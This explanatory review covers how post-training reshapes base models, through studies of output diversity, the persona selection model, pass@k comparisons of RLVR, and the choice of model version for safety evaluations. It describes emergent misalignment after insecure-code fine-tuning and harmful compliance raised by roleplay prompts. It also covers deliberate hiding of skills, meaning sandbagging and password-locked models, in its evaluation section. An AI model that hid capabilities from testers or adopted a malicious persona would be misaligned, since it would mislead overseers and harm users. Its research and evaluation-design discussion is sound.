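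Hide-and-seek tests whether a model can be unpredictable when being predictable lowers its score. In each round, the model chose a hiding place, and an opposing program that could read the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. The best strategy is to choose uniformly at random, which gives a net score of about 71.

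| 70B version | Unevenness of number sequences (χ²) | Hide-and-seek net score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | 43.6 | −38.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | 21.8 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | 22.9 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 18.3 | −33.6 |

The prompts can't easily explain this gap, because they were short instructions without examples, in each model's usual format, which should have favoured the assistants. A better objection is that hide-and-seek doesn't require much understanding. A model that ignored the game and picked places at random would get the ideal score, so the base model's 51.0 is evidence that it varied its choices, but not that it played strategically.

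West and Potts had the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each write five four-line poems on each of four topics. People then compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. Its poem was the overall favorite on one topic, but its poems had the lowest median rank for preference. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The study is small, with only 60 poems, but the result is what one would expect if post-training rewards what people like.

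Later work on smaller models suggests that much of the variety disappears during SFT. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B fifteen random tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a prime number below 50. They tried 100 different openings for each task, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to more formal ones. The base models' distributions varied widely with the wording. After SFT, all 100 openings gave similar distributions, close to one that some opening had already produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the probability further, mostly on the same few answers.

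The pattern failed for integers from 1 to 500, where the later stages didn't concentrate probability as expected. For open-ended requests, such as naming a random colour, Samanta and colleagues couldn't find a matching distribution in the base model. Where the pattern holds, SFT seems to have made one of the base model's existing behaviours the default.

### The character that post-training selects

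The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, applies a similar idea to an assistant's whole character. To predict a novel, a speech or a forum thread, a base model must predict what particular people would say, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. According to the persona selection model, post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the general idea.

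The account helps explain why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so such training may shift the Assistant towards a malicious character. The wider change doesn't occur if the prompts in the training data explicitly request insecure code, which is consistent with the account because writing such code on request isn't a sign of malice.

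Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside the network. They had three assistant models play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers that the network computes at a given layer, and averaged them for each role. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for the default Assistant and the average for the other roles:

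a = h̄(Assistant) − h̄(other roles)

This direction was close to the one along which the roles varied most. Consultants and reviewers were towards the Assistant's end, while ghosts, hermits and bards were towards the opposite end.

Two experiments suggest that the axis predates post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the transcripts from the assistant version of Gemma 2 27B through its base version and found nearly identical main directions of variation in the two. Because both versions processed the same text, this shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters in much the same way, but not that it would produce the Assistant by default.

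In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' activations while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious or spiritual purposes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters already in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

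A model can still play the other characters after post-training. When Lu and colleagues sent harmful questions to the three assistant models directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the responses were harmful. When they instructed the models to play a character likely to comply, the rate was between 65.3% and 88.5%.

Marks and colleagues also report evidence against the strictest version of their account, in which an assistant model remains a pure predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued with the outcome that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected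 how the model completed the user's words.

Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network might have goals of its own and be playing the part of the Assistant. At the other, it might be a neutral simulator, with all goal-directed behaviour coming from the characters. Between these, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim. They explain some mistakes that don't seem human, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as failures to simulate the Assistant well. That may be right, but explaining mistakes this way makes the account harder to refute.

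Marks and colleagues are less sure that the persona account will hold as post-training scales up. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman chess play in a network that began with random parameters and had no characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. They expect much longer post-training to create more opportunities for such behaviour to develop without one. The account didn't seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this.

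## Testing latent capability with repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Most of the comparisons so far gave each version of a model one attempt at each question. When post-training raises a single-attempt score, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just solve more reliably the ones it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by letting the model answer each question many times.

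### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt, the base model scores 2% and the trained model scores 45%. With more attempts, the trained model's score soon levels off at 50%, while the base model's keeps rising. The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts, and with 128 attempts it scores about 92%.

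Which model is more useful depends on whether anyone can pick out the right answer. A programmer with good automatic tests can run 128 candidate programs and keep the one that works. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't check answers this way, and is much better off with the trained model.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

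C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the sample are all incorrect. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

At large k, a model will sometimes guess a short numerical answer by luck. Failing every attempt doesn't mean that the model can't solve the problem, since a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average will still fail all of 128 attempts more than half the time.

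### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning abilities. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained with RLVR but no SFT. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. Both versions received the same prompt, without solved examples, which if anything should have disadvantaged the base models.

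The trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models caught up and then passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The researchers also tested two models known for high scores on AIME24, and their initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared as k rose.

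To check for lucky guesses, they read the working behind each model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, those it got right in under 5% of attempts. At least one solution was sound throughout for 24 of the base model's 25 such questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, they found sound working for five of the six base-model successes they could judge and four of the trained model's six. The samples are small, but luck clearly doesn't explain most of the base models' successes.

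Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already produce, but also causes it to lose some of them. On AIME24, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Distillation trains a model on the worked solutions of a stronger one. Unlike the RLVR-trained model, the distilled model scored higher than the base model at every k.

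The study's coding and image tests showed the same crossing curves, but they started from models that had already gone through some post-training. Only the mathematics results compare a true base model with the same model after RLVR.

A formula in Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, helps to explain why gains at k = 1 can be so large without anything new. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

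q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, and the starting model is right 2% of the time. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, and the success rate rises to 75%. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99%. Training can't raise the probability of a response that starts at zero.

The formula can't explain the losses that Yue and colleagues found, because under it no problem's success rate ever falls. One possible cause is that all problems share the same parameters, so reinforcing a method that works on one problem can crowd out the method another problem needs. Reduced randomness was part of the cause. When the researchers raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's, its scores at large k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

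### Cases where reinforcement learning goes further

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample. The researchers built puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on a tape. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in pre-training. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as GGRBB. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0% at pass@128 on 100 test puzzles, which means it failed on all of at least 12,800 attempts.

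Ordinary RLVR had no effect because every attempt earned a reward of zero. The researchers therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved at first, but progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the final model scored 100%.

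The starting model may in theory have had a tiny chance of writing a correct program, but nobody could have found one with a reasonable amount of sampling. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have meaningfully extended what the model can do, at least on one narrow family of puzzles. However, the starting model was already an assistant, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can add but does not measure the gap between a base model and the trained model.

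In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) investigated when such gains occur. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, provided that the problems used for reinforcement learning took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally.

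So the gains required a task that pre-training had covered only a little, and practice problems at the edge of the model's ability. Pre-training still had to include some examples. When the researchers set problems in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if simple examples of that context made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but succeeded at 1%.

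In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, this raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. The figures exclude some runs on the earliest checkpoints that failed to improve. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that the SFT stage causes the narrowing reported elsewhere.

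That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study had no SFT stage and still narrowed. Other differences between the studies might matter more. The 1B model had seen little text when reinforcement learning began, so it had more left to learn. Its curves also stop at k = 32, and some base models in the earlier study needed far more attempts than that to catch up.

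Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that, for agents, repeated attempts can't replace a longer interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use it in a second search. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such questions and gave the original and trained versions 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The trained version solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained version's lead grew rather than shrank as the number of attempts increased.

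The lead is small, though. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The argument about sequential searches is sound, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

### Whole solutions, component skills, or neither

The framework in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) makes most of these results compatible. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities depends on what the model can do before training. The two relevant measurements are how often the model already produces complete solutions and how well it carries out each component skill when told which one to use.

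If the model already produces some complete solutions when sampled, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent, and most of the gain appears at small k, where the model gets few samples per problem. If the model has the components of a solution but rarely or never combines them correctly, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, but only if some attempts succeed and earn a reward. If the model lacks the components, it needs other training first.

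Qu tested this on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each problem combined two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Three small models, at least one already instruction-tuned, learned both operations almost perfectly in isolation. None then solved any of the 150 combined problems, with 64 attempts at each.

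Reinforcement learning left two of the three models at zero but raised Gemma-3-1B to 48% at pass@1. According to its training logs, Gemma-3-1B had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, so it received an occasional reward to learn from. The two models that had failed needed only a few demonstrations. After 100 worked combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the problems at pass@1, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%.

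Most of the mathematics benchmarks in the study by Yue and colleagues probably belong to the first case, where sampling could already find complete solutions. The 11-to-14-operation problems are near the border with the second case. Manufactoria is harder to place because nobody measured the component skills before training. Sorting studies once their results are known is also much easier than predicting those results, and Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring component skills improves on counting complete solutions. A test of components can also miss a skill that the model has, since some models could use an operation inside a full solution while failing almost every test of that operation alone.

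### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Bansal and colleagues call testing at frontier scale essential future work, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RLVR would let a model surpass its base model. Leading laboratories now spend far more on RLVR than any of these studies did, so the narrowing found in short runs may not apply to their models.

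According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A result like this doesn't by itself show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning. Testing that would mean giving the base model many attempts at the same 30-hour job, which would be very expensive.

Pass@k is less informative on long tasks because the attempts would probably fail even if the model can usually do each step. If a job has 50 steps that must all succeed, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that to 98% per step, the model will finish more than one attempt in three. No practical amount of sampling would have revealed that the base model could do the job. Li and Liu propose counting a capability as new if the model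 couldn't reach it before within a realistic budget. By that standard, the 50-step job is a new capability, even though training only made each step more reliable. This definition seems right for assessing risk.

### Which version a safety evaluation should test

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. A test that underestimates a model's capabilities can leave it without those safeguards.

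In 2024, AI safety researchers debated whether such tests should include the base model. Google DeepMind was then running them on models after RLHF. The worry was that RLHF can train a model to stop displaying a skill without removing it. One analogy was a chess program whose trainers reward it for close games but punish it for winning. It would look mediocre from its results, although losing narrowly on purpose takes considerable skill. The base model has not been through RLHF, so testing it might give a more accurate picture.

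Chess games mostly appear in pre-training data as lists of moves in standard notation, so a model may play better when it continues such a list than when it discusses a position in a chat. The same could be true of other skills a model learned from documents.

The main reply was that developers want their models to be good at software engineering and long tasks, so post-training strengthens those skills instead of hiding them. Base models do poorly on such tasks even with a careful prompt, as METR's scores of 5% and 30% for two versions of GPT-4 suggest. Concealment is more of a concern for weapons and cybercrime, where developers train models to refuse. A helpful-only model, which is post-trained to perform tasks as well as it can but not to refuse, is the better test for those subjects. The person who raised the worry agreed that such a model would score higher than the base model, possibly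 much higher.

Testing the base model wouldn't reliably avoid refusals either. According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, the base models in one set of tests refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. And Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at a right one.

The chess analogy still describes a real possibility. In later experiments, researchers trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Prompting worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, with the models whose skill was hardest to bring out, fine-tuning was far more effective than prompting. These results favour testing a model after additional training rather than before it, whatever the reason for the low score.

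Google DeepMind has since defined the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model could reach after as much fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation as a motivated bad actor would be likely to apply. This gives testers a stopping point, which they need because further improvement is nearly always possible. The right test also depends on the attacker's access, since someone who steals or downloads a model's parameters can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which a user of a chat website can't do.

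OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest capability settings and the best available agent software. If OpenAI plans to release the parameters, the model should also be fine-tuned. OpenAI treats even the resulting score as a lower bound, since someone may find a better technique later.

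In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which is little evidence of its ability. The helpful-only version tried, but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model's helpful-only version was more capable at this than Opus 5, though slightly less so than Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not have detected the improvement over Opus 5 by comparing refusals.

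Testing a helpful-only model can't answer every safety question. Whether users can get past a model's refusals, or whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, depends on the version people use, which may include safeguards outside the network. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for instance, are the same underlying model, but Fable comes with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations. Tests of Fable with its safeguards on measure what the public can obtain, and tests of Mythos measure what those organisations can obtain.

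The case for testing base models is strongest when the developer publishes them, because attackers can then use them directly. Repeated sampling matters most when attackers can check results quickly. Someone looking for a software vulnerability can run 128 candidate attacks on a copy of the program and keep any that works, so the base model in the two-problem example would be the more dangerous one. Someone trying to make a pathogen can't check answers that quickly, so one reliable answer would be more useful than 128 uncertain ones.
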